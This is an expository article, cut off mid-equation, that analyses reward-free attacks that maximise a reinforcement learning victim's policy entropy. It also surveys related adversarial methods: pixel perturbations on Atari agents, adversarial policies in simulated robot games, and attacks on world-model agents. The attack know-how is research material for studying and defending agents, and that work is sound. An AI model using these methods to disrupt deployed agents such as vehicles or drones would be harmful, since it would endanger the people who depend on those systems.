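# Reward-free attacks on reinforcement learners by maximising a victim's policy entropy

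## What the attack is and what the attacker can see

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. A trained agent may have to share its surroundings with other agents, some of which may be there to disrupt it. In a reward-free attack, the disrupting agent (the attacker) never learns what earned the trained agent (the victim) its score. *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues, 2021) describes one such attacker, which watches the victim's actions, estimates how uncertain the victim is in each situation, and learns to steer play towards the situations where the uncertainty is greatest.

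Fujimoto and his co-authors, all at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, asked how well an attacker could do from the victim's actions alone. They doubted that keeping a reward function secret protects a system from attack. The attack matters because this secrecy looks like a defence. The maker of a delivery drone need not publish the drone's reward function, and an opponent who does not know what the drone is for would seem to have trouble disrupting it.

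### Rewards, policies and values

An agent deals with its environment one time step at a time. It starts in a state, $s$, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and takes an action, $a$. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects as much reward as possible over time. That requires some rule for weighing reward now against reward later. The usual one is the discounted return, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define as

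$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

Here $R$ is the reward function and $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ is the discount factor. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$.

The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy. In a board game that pays 1 for a win and nothing before the end, with $\gamma = 0.9$, a position from which the agent is certain to win in ten moves has a value of $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. If the win takes twenty moves, the value is about 0.12. An agent that has learned $Q$ can always take the action with the highest value, or it can turn the values into probabilities with a softmax, which gives higher-valued actions exponentially more weight.

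With two agents the environment becomes a two-player Markov game. "Markov" means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the two players' actions. Fujimoto and colleagues write their game as

$$M = (S, (A_{\text{att}}, A_{\text{vic}}), P, R_{\text{vic}})$$

that is, a set of states, a set of actions for each player, the transition probabilities, and one reward function, which belongs to the victim. An ordinary Markov game has a second reward function for the other player, and here there is none. The victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker trains, so from the attacker's side the victim is just another part of the environment: the attacker acts, the victim responds with its fixed probabilities, and a new state follows. The attacker therefore faces a normal single-agent learning problem that lacks only something to maximise. Fujimoto and colleagues fill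 the gap with the victim's policy entropy.

### Policy entropy and the attack in outline

Entropy is a number for how spread out a set of probabilities is. The 2021 attack uses two versions of it. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that the victim takes action $i$ in state $s$, the Shannon entropy is

$$H(s) = -\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i$$

and the Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is

$$H_{0.5}(s) = 2 \log \sum_i \sqrt{\pi_i}$$

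Both are zero when one action is certain. Both reach their maximum, $\log n$ for $n$ actions, when all the actions are equally likely.

Suppose that in some state the victim goes left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1. With natural logarithms, the Shannon entropy is $0.9 \times 0.105 + 0.1 \times 2.303 = 0.325$. For the Rényi entropy, the square roots of the probabilities are 0.949 and 0.316, their sum is 1.265, the logarithm of that is 0.235, and doubling it gives 0.470. The maximum for two actions, which represents complete uncertainty, is $\log 2$, or 0.693. The Shannon entropy is a little under half of this maximum, and the Rényi entropy is about two-thirds of it. The Rényi entropy is higher because the square root inflates small probabilities. If the probability of going right falls to 0.01, the Shannon entropy drops to 0.056, while the Rényi entropy is still 0.181.

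Neither formula contains a reward. Anyone who knows the victim's action probabilities can compute both, and anyone who watches for long enough can estimate those probabilities by counting. So the attacker can put the victim's entropy where a reward would normally go and maximise

$$V_{\text{att}}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t H_{\text{vic}}(s_t)\right]$$

which is the discounted total of the victim's entropy over the states that play passes through. Because it is a total, the attacker may accept a state of low entropy now if several states of high entropy lie beyond it.

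The attack has three stages, none of which uses wins or losses. The attacker first explores by playing against the victim with the entropy of its own policy as the reward, which pushes it to vary its play and reach many different states. It then keeps playing with the policy it has learned, and records the course of each game and how often the victim took each action in each state. From these counts it computes the victim's empirical entropy, which is the entropy of the observed action frequencies. Finally, it stops playing and learns a new policy from the records alone (batch reinforcement learning), with the empirical entropy as the reward.

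### Where the idea came from

The same laboratory had been working on antagonistic agents, which Dowling, Fujimoto and Hodas (2020) defined in *Policy Convergence Under the Influence of Antagonistic Agents in Markov Games* as agents whose objective is the negative of their victim's. Such an agent has the victim's reward function with the sign reversed, so its attack is not reward-free.

Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues presented *The Effect of Antagonistic Behavior in Reinforcement Learning* at a workshop of the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in February 2021. They considered a designer who cannot access the environment's reward function but wants to impede a well-trained victim. Their attacker aims to reduce the victim's value over time instead of trying to win. They concluded that one can look for weaknesses in a well-trained agent without direct access to the environment's rewards.

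The word "direct" matters because a value function is a forecast of discounted reward, so an attacker that can read the victim's value function has much of the benefit of knowing the reward. Fujimoto and colleagues take this view in their next paper, where they include an attacker with the reward $-V_{\text{vic}}(s_{t+1})$ only for comparison and call it a type of "cheater".

The next paper, *Reward-Free Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced value with entropy. It appeared at ICML and NeurIPS workshops in 2021, with the same abstract at both. The abstract gives autonomous vehicles and delivery drones as examples of what an attacker might want to disrupt. It ends with a call for a better understanding of policy obfuscation, which means changing an agent's behaviour so that an observer learns less from it. Fujimoto and colleagues ran their experiments on board games and a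 simple simulation of agents moving in two dimensions, not on vehicles or drones.

### What attackers may know

Researchers usually sort attacks by how much the attacker has to know, since an attack that needs less knowledge threatens more systems. An attacker may have, from most knowledge to least, the weights of the victim's neural network, the victim's value function, the result of the game, the victim's actions along with the states, or the states alone. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025) rank attacks similarly in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and point out that attacks relying on less knowledge are harder to design and typically do less harm.

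In early work, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents that three different learning algorithms had trained to play four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Their attacker took no part in the game but altered the image that the agent received, which makes this an observation perturbation. The attacker knew the network's weights (white-box access), so it could compute which direction to shift each pixel to make the agent's preferred action less likely. It then shifted every pixel that way by a small amount, $\epsilon$. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 in many cases cut the agent's score by half or more. Storing the image in ordinary 8-bit form would erase a change that small.

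Huang and colleagues then tested an attacker without access to the victim's weights. The attacker trained its own agent on the same game, worked out the pixel changes that would fool that agent, and applied them to the victim. For most games this still did significant damage, though less than an attack using the victim's weights, and less again when the attacker did not know which algorithm had trained the victim. But training a substitute agent requires access to the game and its score, so this attacker still needs the reward.

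Attackers can have other combinations of the two kinds of knowledge. In 2023 Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman, in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let attackers in a simulated football game read parts of the victim's internal state at every step. Attackers that saw the victim's action probabilities and value estimate did better than a control attacker that saw neither. Those that saw the activations inside its network did as well after 5 million time steps of training as the control did after 50 million. All of these attackers, including the control, trained on the football score. By contrast, the AAAI-21 attacker has access to the victim's value but receives no reward from the game.

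Assuming that an attacker can rewrite a victim's camera image is a large assumption, whatever the attacker knows. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) dropped this assumption in *Adversarial Policies*. Their attacker could harm the victim only through its own legal actions in a shared environment, just as a pedestrian can affect what a driverless car's camera records only by moving around in front of it. They called such an attacker an adversarial policy. It could play against the victim without limit but could not read the victim's weights or activations (black-box access), and the victim did not change.

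Their games were contests between simulated robots: a penalty shootout, two forms of sumo wrestling, and You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker. The victims had already trained for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps against old versions of their opponents. The attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% of that. Its only reward came at the end of each game, positive if it won and negative if it lost or drew.

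In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker played the blocker and won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It never stood up, but dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the victim, playing the runner, fell over without being touched. To find out why, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim by replacing its view of the opponent's position with a constant. The blinded victim won 99% of games against the attacker, even though it did worse against a normal opponent, which now won 78%. The attack therefore worked through what the victim saw. Strange behaviour alone does not explain the effect, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

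The results were less consistent elsewhere. In sumo between humanoid robots, where falling over means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim toppled while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the attacker won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, which was worse than ordinary opponents managed. The attacker did poorly against four-legged robots, which Gleave and colleagues attributed to its having fewer joint positions with which to influence the victim's observations, 15 rather than 24. As a defence, they trained the victim further against the attacker that had beaten it. In You Shall Not Pass, this cut that attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new attacker against the retrained victim, and it won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying down and tripping the runner.

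Gleave's attacker trains on almost the same signal as its victim did, because in a game with one winner and one loser, the attacker's reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. Many would still call this attacker weak because it sees nothing of the victim's internals. Fujimoto and colleagues' attacker has even less access, since it sees only states and actions and cannot use $-R_{\text{vic}}$.

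Earlier work gave some reason to think that actions might be more useful to an attacker than rewards. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) studied an attacker that could eavesdrop on Atari-playing agents but could not play the game itself. The attacker always saw the states, and in some experiments it also saw the actions, the rewards, or both. It trained a model on these observations and used the model to work out harmful changes to the victim's input. A model that predicted the victim's actions worked best, about as well as an attacker with full access to the game. A model that predicted future reward generally needed larger changes to do the same harm. With states alone, the attacker could only train a model to predict the next frame, which usually worked less well than predicting actions but came close in Breakout.

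Andam and colleagues have since disrupted teams of cooperating agents with even less access, using one attacker that sees only the agents' observations and another that sees nothing. But both can tamper with the victim's input, so seeing less does not simply make them weaker than Fujimoto's attacker, which can only make legal moves. Developers deciding which attacks to worry about have to consider what an opponent could do as well as what it could see.

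### What the 2021 attack still assumes

Fujimoto's attacker can manage without the reward, but it needs a good deal else.

The attacker needs to see the full state, because it keeps a separate tally of the victim's actions for every state and must recognise a state when it comes up again. Board games allow this because both players see the whole board. Fujimoto and colleagues list perfect information among the limitations of their experiments and leave the case where one side cannot see the underlying state to future work.

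The method also needs a discrete set of actions, because it can only count separate options. Board game moves are already separate, but a car's steering angle must first be divided into ranges.

The attack requires the victim's policy to stay fixed, because a tally describes the policy that produced it and its old entries go out of date if the victim keeps learning. Gleave and colleagues, who made the same assumption, argue that it is realistic because standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. By this argument, the assumption is most likely to hold for the most carefully developed systems.

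The attacker also needs a very large number of games. In the recording stage, Fujimoto and colleagues collected 100,000 transitions (each one a state, an action and the state that followed) and a million victim actions, after an exploration stage that required games of its own. Games of Breakthrough, a board game in which each side races to get a piece to the far edge, averaged between roughly 20 and 100 moves in their experiments, so a million victim actions means at least ten thousand games. Playing that many is easy with a simulator and a copy of the victim. Against a vehicle on the road, each "game" would be a real encounter, and somebody would probably notice. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the attack uses large amounts of observation to make up for the lack of other knowledge.

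Some of their experiments give the attacker more access than this. In one set, on board games and a group navigation task, the attacker computes the entropy from the victim's true action probabilities instead of counting actions. They justify this as showing what would happen once an attacker had watched for long enough, but it still requires access to the victim's internals. Only the experiments with the three-stage method, on the board games Breakthrough and Havannah, limit the attacker to what it can observe.

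### What counts as success

Fujimoto and colleagues informally define a reward-free attack as a sequence of actions by an attacker who doesn't know the environment's rewards that either lowers the victim's expected returns or increases negative side effects. Maximising the victim's policy entropy is one heuristic for mounting such an attack, and others could exist.

Anyone who has the victim's reward function, such as a developer testing the agent, can easily measure how much the attack lowers its returns. The attacker doesn't have that function and can generally only guess at the damage.

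Side effects are harder to define. For board games, Fujimoto and colleagues use the average number of moves per game, reasoning that an expert player wants to win as quickly as possible. Discounting partly supports this choice, since in the earlier example, delaying a certain win from ten moves to twenty cut its value from 0.35 to 0.12. They accept that the measure might not suit Go, where an artificial player may continue until no moves are left. The measure also allows an attacker to succeed while losing nearly every game, as long as the games get longer. The entropy-maximising attacker succeeded this way in one of the Breakthrough experiments.

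## Whether making a victim uncertain makes it do worse

The attack uses the victim's policy entropy as a proxy for harm. Fujimoto and colleagues give reasons to expect this proxy to work often, though they list the lack of theory about entropy as a limitation of their work.

### The argument from predictability

At the extreme, a policy that gives every action the same probability in every state ignores its surroundings, and the researchers believe it is useless for most purposes. Many real applications also need predictable behaviour. For example, an autonomous car surrounded by people should not be equally likely to choose "stop" and "go".

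Fujimoto and colleagues make a more specific argument about board games. A player close to winning usually has only a few moves that lead to the quickest win, and in Connect-4 the number of such moves shrinks as the win approaches. A well-trained player puts most of its probability on those moves, so its entropy is low where its position is most valuable. An attacker that seeks high entropy would then learn to avoid positions where the victim is nearly certain to win. They claim only that some environments produce this inverse correlation between entropy and value. They later suggest that a strong correlation of this kind might explain their most striking result, but they do not report measuring it.

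Their own exception is rock-paper-scissors. The equilibrium strategy plays each option a third of the time and breaks even on average against any opponent. Its entropy is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms), the maximum for three actions. If a player starts playing rock half the time and the other two options a quarter of the time each, the entropy falls only to 1.04 nats, yet an opponent who always plays paper now wins half the games and loses a quarter. An attacker in this game should therefore try to lower the victim's entropy. The same is true of many games in which players move simultaneously or hide information, because opponents can exploit a predictable player.

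The board-game argument has a gap even when both players can see the whole board. A player who is about to lose may also have only one good move. If the attacker in Connect-4 has three in a row with an open end, the victim must block, and a competent one will almost certainly do so. The threat lowers the victim's entropy, so an attacker that maximises only that entropy has a reason not to make it.

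### Value and the length of a game

Fujimoto and colleagues prove one result about what happens when an attacker lowers a victim's value, their Theorem 1. It concerns finite, turn-based, zero-sum games with no element of chance and no reward before the end, when the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. The victim has the optimal value function, $V^*$, and follows a greedy policy, which means that it always takes the action with the highest value. If the victim goes on to win, the number of steps left from state $s$ is

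$$n = \log_\gamma V^*(s)$$

The proof is by induction, working backwards from the win. One step before the win, the victim gets no immediate reward and moves to a state worth 1, so its current state is worth $0 + \gamma \times 1 = \gamma$. Now suppose every state $i$ steps from the win is worth $\gamma^i$. A state one step further back leads to one of these, again with no immediate reward, so it is worth $\gamma \times \gamma^i = \gamma^{i+1}$. A state $n$ steps from the win is therefore worth $\gamma^n$, and taking the logarithm to base $\gamma$ recovers $n$.

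With $\gamma = 0.9$, a value of 0.59 means five steps remain, since $\log 0.59 / \log 0.9$ is 5.0. A value of 0.35 means ten steps remain, as in the earlier board-game example. For a victim that is going to win, a lower value therefore means a longer game.

The theorem is correct, but it supports the attack less than it might seem to, because it applies only when the victim wins. A victim that will lose in $n$ steps has a value of $-\gamma^n$, which is negative and so has no real logarithm. The relationship between game length and value also reverses. A losing victim is better off in a longer game, since its value is −0.59 with five steps to go and −0.35 with ten. An attacker therefore does the most damage by winning quickly, but average game length would count a quick win as a failure.

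An attack is also hard to fit into the theorem's assumptions. If $V^*$ is the value when both sides play perfectly, a victim that can win in ten steps will never need more than ten, whatever the attacker does, and may need fewer if the attacker plays badly. Real victims have learned approximations of $V^*$, and an attacker has to exploit the errors in them, but the theorem doesn't account for these errors.

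Entropy does not appear in the theorem. The theorem's victim is greedy, so it takes one action with certainty and, except when actions tie exactly, its policy has zero entropy in every state. An attacker that tried to maximise this entropy would receive zero reward everywhere and learn nothing.

### What a softmax policy's entropy measures

To give the attacker something to maximise, the victim's policy has to spread its probability over several actions. In the board-game experiments where the attacker has access to the victim's policy, Fujimoto and colleagues take that policy to be the softmax of the victim's action values. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the softmax with a temperature, $T$:

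$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the best action, and a high one spreads it out.

Adding the same constant, $c$, to every action value in a state multiplies the top of the fraction and every term at the bottom by $e^{c/T}$, which cancels. The probabilities and the entropy stay the same, but the victim's expected return changes by $c$. The entropy of a softmax policy therefore depends only on the gaps between action values, not on whether those values are high or low.

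Take a victim with two actions and a temperature of 0.5:

| Action values | Shannon entropy (nats) | Rényi entropy of order 0.5 (nats) | Victim's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 and −0.9 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| −0.9 and −0.9 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.90 |

Of the top two rows, the attacker prefers the state where every choice is safe for the victim to the state where one choice is disastrous. It is also indifferent between the top and bottom rows, although the victim is nearly certain to win in one and lose in the other. Switching to Rényi entropy changes the middle figure but not the ranking.

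Discounting by itself links entropy to game length. Suppose one move wins and the other loses, and the game lasts five more steps either way. The action values are 0.59 and −0.59, and the Shannon entropy at the same temperature is 0.29 nats. If the game lasts twenty more steps, the values are 0.12 and −0.12 and the entropy is 0.66 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69. The choice still decides the game, but discounting has shrunk the gap between the values. An attacker that maximises entropy therefore favours positions far from the end of the game, which might lengthen games without making the victim more likely to lose.

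Entropy also depends on the number of available moves, because maximum entropy grows with it. A position with many moves can therefore produce high entropy even if only one of them is any good. Fujimoto and colleagues write their softmax without a temperature, which is equivalent to setting $T = 1$. With true action values between −1 and 1, this gives a very flat policy. If a victim has twenty legal moves, of which one wins at once and the other nineteen lose at once, the softmax gives the winning move a probability of 0.28. The entropy is 2.71 nats, about nine-tenths of the maximum for twenty moves.

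Softmax entropy shows how close together a victim's action values are, so high entropy does not have to mean erratic play. When Fujimoto and colleagues evaluate their board-game agents, they switch off the random moves used in training, and each agent plays the move it values most. A victim in a high-entropy position may then make the same move every time.

### Critical states

Other researchers have treated low entropy as the sign that a state matters. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) wanted to help people decide when to trust a robot. They reasoned that the robot's choice hardly affects the outcome in most states, and that people need to see what it does in the few states where the choice matters a great deal. For example, a car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down slightly with little effect, but a car must brake when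 the vehicle in front slams on its brakes. They call a state critical when the policy's entropy there falls below a threshold or, under an alternative definition, when the best action has a much higher value than the average action.

These definitions suit agents that learn by maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for entropy to the reward. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \left(R(s_t, a_t) + \alpha H(s_t)\right)\right]$$

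where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the bonus and $H$ is the entropy of the agent's own policy. Such an agent learns to act randomly where randomness costs little and purposefully where it costs a lot. Even so, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues found action values a more reliable guide than entropy, because a policy can learn to exploit quirks of its environment to raise its entropy. If the environment clips extreme actions to a fixed limit, for instance, an agent can vary its output beyond that limit and collect the bonus with no effect on what it does.

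Lin and colleagues used the same idea for an attack that alters the images an Atari-playing agent receives. It alters them only when the agent strongly prefers one action, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest action probabilities. In Pong, an agent has no strong preference while the ball is far from its paddle, and altering the image then doesn't affect the score. As the ball arrives, the agent strongly prefers one direction, and a small alteration makes it move the other way and miss. Across five games, this attack reduced the agents' rewards as much as attacking every frame did, while altering a quarter as many frames. Lin and colleagues interpret a uniform action distribution in a well-trained agent as a sign that all its actions are equally good.

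Fujimoto's attacker seeks out the states that Lin's attacker ignores. Both approaches can be sensible because the attackers have different powers. Lin's attacker can make the victim take the wrong action, so it gains most in states where a wrong action reduces the victim's reward most. Fujimoto's attacker cannot choose the victim's action, so if it leads a competent victim into one of these critical states, the victim will probably choose correctly. In the middle row of the table, for example, the victim picks the good action 97% of the time.

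Entropy can still be a good guide to harm under some conditions, such as when the victim is uncertain mostly in states where no action will help. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) describes control tasks with this structure. A quadrotor or a fast vehicle must act precisely at a few critical moments. Otherwise it may enter a state from which it cannot recover. Every action there leads to a similarly poor result, so the agent's action probabilities spread out.

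In their toy example, an agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number takes it to a good state and any other number to a bad one. It then picks again. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. For a continuous action, the entropy of a uniform choice is the logarithm of the width of the range, so it can be negative. In the good state the agent must stay within a range of width 0.2 to get the reward of 1, which gives an entropy of −1.61. In the bad state it can use the full range of width 2, which gives 0.69. An attacker that could push the agent towards the state with more entropy would choose the bad one, changing the agent's reward from 1 to −1.

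A victim may also be uncertain because it has failed to learn that a state is critical. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues call these states false negatives and give the example of a car that does not recognise that stopping at a red light is critical. In such a state the action matters, a good action exists, and the victim may well not take it. The car that is undecided between stopping and going among pedestrians is another example. An attacker that finds such states has found a real weakness. Lin's reading of a uniform distribution does not apply here because it assumes a well-trained agent.

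The remaining case that favours the attacker is the one Fujimoto and colleagues describe, in which the victim wins by passing through positions with few good moves, and keeping its entropy high keeps it out of them. Even then, the attacker needs legal moves that lead to worse positions for the victim. If every move wins for the victim in the uncertain positions the attacker can reach, as in the top row of the table, the attacker will steer the victim into winning positions.

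### A direct test on world-model agents

The closest direct test of entropy as a target is in *ARB4WM*, a benchmark of attacks on agents with world models. These agents learn to predict how their environment will respond and train their policies partly on the futures they predict. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four variants of one such design, called Dreamer, on 20 simulated tasks. Ten involve manipulating objects with a robot arm, such as opening a window, and ten involve problems such as walking or balancing a pole.

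The attacker has white-box access and makes small changes to the pixels of the images that the agent receives. The researchers compared five objectives for choosing those changes:

- raising the entropy of the agent's policy;
- lowering the value that the agent predicts for its situation;
- shifting the policy as far as possible from what it would have been on the clean image;
- shifting the agent's internal representation of its situation;
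- widening the gap between what the agent's world model predicted and what the agent infers from the image.

For each of the 80 pairings of agent and task, they averaged performance over a range of perturbation sizes and two ways of computing the perturbation, then recorded which objective did the most damage. Lowering the predicted value did the most damage in 32 pairings, raising entropy in 28, shifting the policy in 12, and the other two objectives in 4 each.

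These results are good evidence that making an agent uncertain can make it perform much worse. Raising entropy beat the more obvious tactic of shifting the policy more than twice as often as it lost, and it did nearly as well as an objective that relies on the agent's own forecast of reward. But the margins were sometimes small. On a scale where 1 means full performance at every perturbation size, the R2-Dreamer agent scored 0.87 on the manipulation tasks under random noise, 0.47 when the attacker raised its entropy, 0.50 when the attacker lowered its predicted value and 0.59 when the attacker shifted its policy. On the other ten tasks the corresponding scores were 0.82, 0.38, 0.35 and 0.35, so raising entropy was slightly the weakest of the three objectives there.

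Zhang, Tan and colleagues also computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to the others. Lowering predicted value and raising entropy again had the largest average effect, which suggests that these attacks exploit weaknesses the agents share. The comparison covered a single task, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target.

These results carry over only partly to an attacker that acts in the world, because altering an image doesn't change the victim's real situation. The victim with action values of 0.9 and −0.9 normally picks the good action 97% of the time and expects a return of 0.85. If an altered image makes it choose at random, the action values stay the same, so its expected return falls to zero. An attacker limited to legal moves can make the same victim equally uncertain by leading it to a state where both actions are worth 0.9, which raises its expected return to 0.9.

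The tasks also differ from board games in a way that favours the entropy objective. The agents choose continuous actions such as joint movements, so greater entropy means greater variance in those movements. Zhang, Tan and colleagues point out that small increases in randomness can build up into unstable forces or missed contact with an object. The attacker also uses the agent's gradients to decide how to change each pixel, which an opponent that only watches the agent's actions cannot do.

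### How training for entropy can make an agent more robust

Some research seems to point the other way. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that an agent trained for both reward and entropy gains some protection against an adversary that changes how the environment responds to actions. The adversary has a limited budget, which it can use for large changes in a few states or small changes in many. Maximum-entropy training maximises a lower bound on the agent's performance against the worst such changes. For discrete actions, the budget against which the guarantee holds is at least as large as the policy's entropy added up over an episode, so more entropy means a larger guaranteed range.

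The guarantee protects performance on a reward $r$ only if the agent trains on a different, more pessimistic reward, built from the logarithm of $r$ and a term for how unpredictable the environment is. That term can be hard to estimate unless the environment is equally unpredictable everywhere. Eysenbach and Levine find that robustness appears only when the entropy bonus has a fairly large weight, and they leave open whether it extends to the sets of disturbances researchers more commonly study.

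Their experiments show why randomness can help. In one, a simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. An agent with standard training always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. The maximum-entropy agent had learned many routes, some of which still worked. In another experiment, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst way to move the hole. Both agents succeeded when the shift was small. Only the maximum-entropy agent succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded beyond that.

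Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, analyse a different disturbance, in which an imagined adversary changes the reward. They show that penalising a policy for straying from a reference policy is equivalent to preparing for the worst change within a limited set. With a uniform reference policy, $\pi_0$, the agent learns the same policy as it would with an entropy bonus. If the penalty has strength $1/\beta$, the amount that the adversary takes off the reward for action $a$ is

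$$\Delta r(a,s) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

For the best policy under the penalty, this equals the action's advantage, which is its value minus the state's value. In the running example, with $1/\beta = 0.5$, the adversary subtracts 0.33 from the action worth 0.9 and adds 1.47 to the action worth −0.9, so both end up at 0.57 and the agent has no reason to prefer either. The agent has hedged in advance by giving the worse action a small probability.

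Brekelmans and colleagues also correct part of the earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine, whose set of possible reward changes excluded the original reward and implied that a stronger entropy bonus could make a policy less robust. Measuring the policy against a uniform reference fixes both problems. Stronger regularisation then makes the policy more robust, as expected, but lowers its score on the regularised objective.

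These findings are consistent with the idea that an attacker can exploit uncertainty, because the two lines of work compare different things. Robustness research compares different agents and finds that those with more entropy can cope with more disturbances. The attack moves a single fixed agent from states where its entropy is low to states where it is high. The disturbances also differ. Robustness research uses changes such as a moved hole or a changed reward, while the attack uses an opponent that watches the agent and chooses where to lead it.

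The effect of a victim's entropy depends more on where it occurs than on how much there is. Eysenbach and Levine trained a maximum-entropy agent to cross a flat area with costly regions near the start. Its entropy was low while it passed those regions and rose afterwards. When they added a new obstacle, the agent often found a way round. An agent with standard training always hit the obstacle, and adding random noise to its actions let it get past only by straying into the costly regions. The maximum-entropy agent had high entropy where it had room to vary its actions, so an attacker steering it towards high entropy would have led it away from danger.

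Training for entropy can also harm performance. In the toy example from Zhang, Chang and Gao, the good state scores $1 - 1.61 = -0.61$ once entropy counts as reward, and the bad state scores $-1 + 0.69 = -0.31$, ignoring a small discount. Soft actor-critic, a standard maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to choose the bad state, while proximal policy optimisation, the researchers' example of a method outside that family, chose the good one. Soft actor-critic also did worse at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot, but better on three other tasks, including controlling a hopping robot. When the researchers modified it to ignore the entropy bonus wherever the bonus badly distorted its action values, its vehicle and quadrotor control improved. A victim trained for entropy on a task that demands precision may therefore have already learned to drift towards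 hopeless states, and an attacker that maximises its entropy would then push it further in a harmful direction.

Fujimoto and colleagues trained the board-game victims in the 2021 attack as deep Q-networks, which learn action values with no bonus for entropy, so nothing in training encouraged the victims to be uncertain only where it was safe.

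## Estimating the victim's entropy from its actions

An attacker that sees only actions has to estimate the victim's entropy. Fujimoto and colleagues' attacker keeps a table of how many times the victim has taken each available action in each state. It computes the empirical entropy of a state from the action frequencies there.

Suppose the victim has acted ten times in some state, choosing one action six times, another three times and a third once. The frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the empirical Shannon entropy is 0.90 nats and the empirical Rényi entropy of order 0.5 is 0.99 nats. The attacker will later use such estimates as its reward, so any systematic error in them changes which states it learns to steer the victim towards.

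### Theorem 2 and its stopping rule

Fujimoto and colleagues support the method with their Theorem 2. It concerns a Markov game with discrete actions in which the attacker plays uniformly at random and can record what the victim does. For any threshold $\varepsilon > 0$, the theorem states, some algorithm approximately converges to within $\varepsilon$ of the victim's entropy in every state the attacker can reach. The proof consists of an algorithm, their Algorithm 1, which works as follows:

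1. Set every action count to zero. Make two tables of entropies, one for previous estimates, $H_0$, which starts at 0 in every state, and one for current estimates, $H_1$, which starts at $\varepsilon$.
2. Play a game. At each step, count the victim's action, recompute the entropy for that state and store it in $H_1$. At the next step, copy that entry into $H_0$.
3. After the game, add up $|H_0(s) - H_1(s)|$ over all states. Stop if the total is below $\varepsilon$, and otherwise play again.

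The proof shows that the algorithm cannot stop until it has visited every reachable state, because each unvisited state contributes $\varepsilon$ to the total. However, the theorem is about the difference between an estimate and the true value, and the proof does not relate this to the difference between two successive estimates.

After a single observation in a state, the recorded action has a frequency of 1, so the estimated entropy is zero. The previous estimate also started at zero, so the state passes the test immediately, even if the victim chooses its actions there at random. The algorithm weakens the test further by copying each new estimate one step later, without waiting for another visit. As a result, the two tables agree at the end of a game on every state visited in it except possibly the last.

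A stricter rule that compares the estimates before and after each new observation would also fail. If a victim chooses between two moves with equal probability, it makes the same move on its first two visits half the time. Both estimates are then zero, so they agree, but the true entropy is 0.69 nats.

Even with more data, one new action can change the attacker's entropy estimate by much less than the estimate's standard error. Suppose a victim goes left with probability 0.9, and the attacker has seen it go left 90 times and right 10 times. Seeing it go left again would change the estimated Shannon entropy by only 0.002 nats, while the standard error is about 0.066 nats, some thirty times as large.

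The estimate converges if the attacker visits every state infinitely often. The action frequencies then approach the true probabilities, and because entropy is a continuous function of the probabilities, the empirical entropy approaches the true entropy. An attacker that wants a given accuracy should therefore set a minimum number of visits per state in advance. It also has to get those visits, which the theorem assumes it can. Algorithm 1 assumes a policy that makes each state as likely as possible to occur, although the attacker in the theorem plays at random.

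### Why counting gives too low an answer

Empirical entropy underestimates the policy's true entropy on average, because chance makes the observed action frequencies more uneven than the underlying probabilities, and an action the attacker has not yet seen is treated as impossible. If the attacker has seen only one action in a state, the estimate for that state is always zero. If the victim chooses between two equally likely actions and the attacker sees two choices, the estimate is 0 half the time and 0.69 nats the other half, so it averages 0.35 nats when the true entropy is 0.69.

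For Shannon entropy, the average error after $N$ observations is approximately

$$-\frac{m-1}{2N}$$

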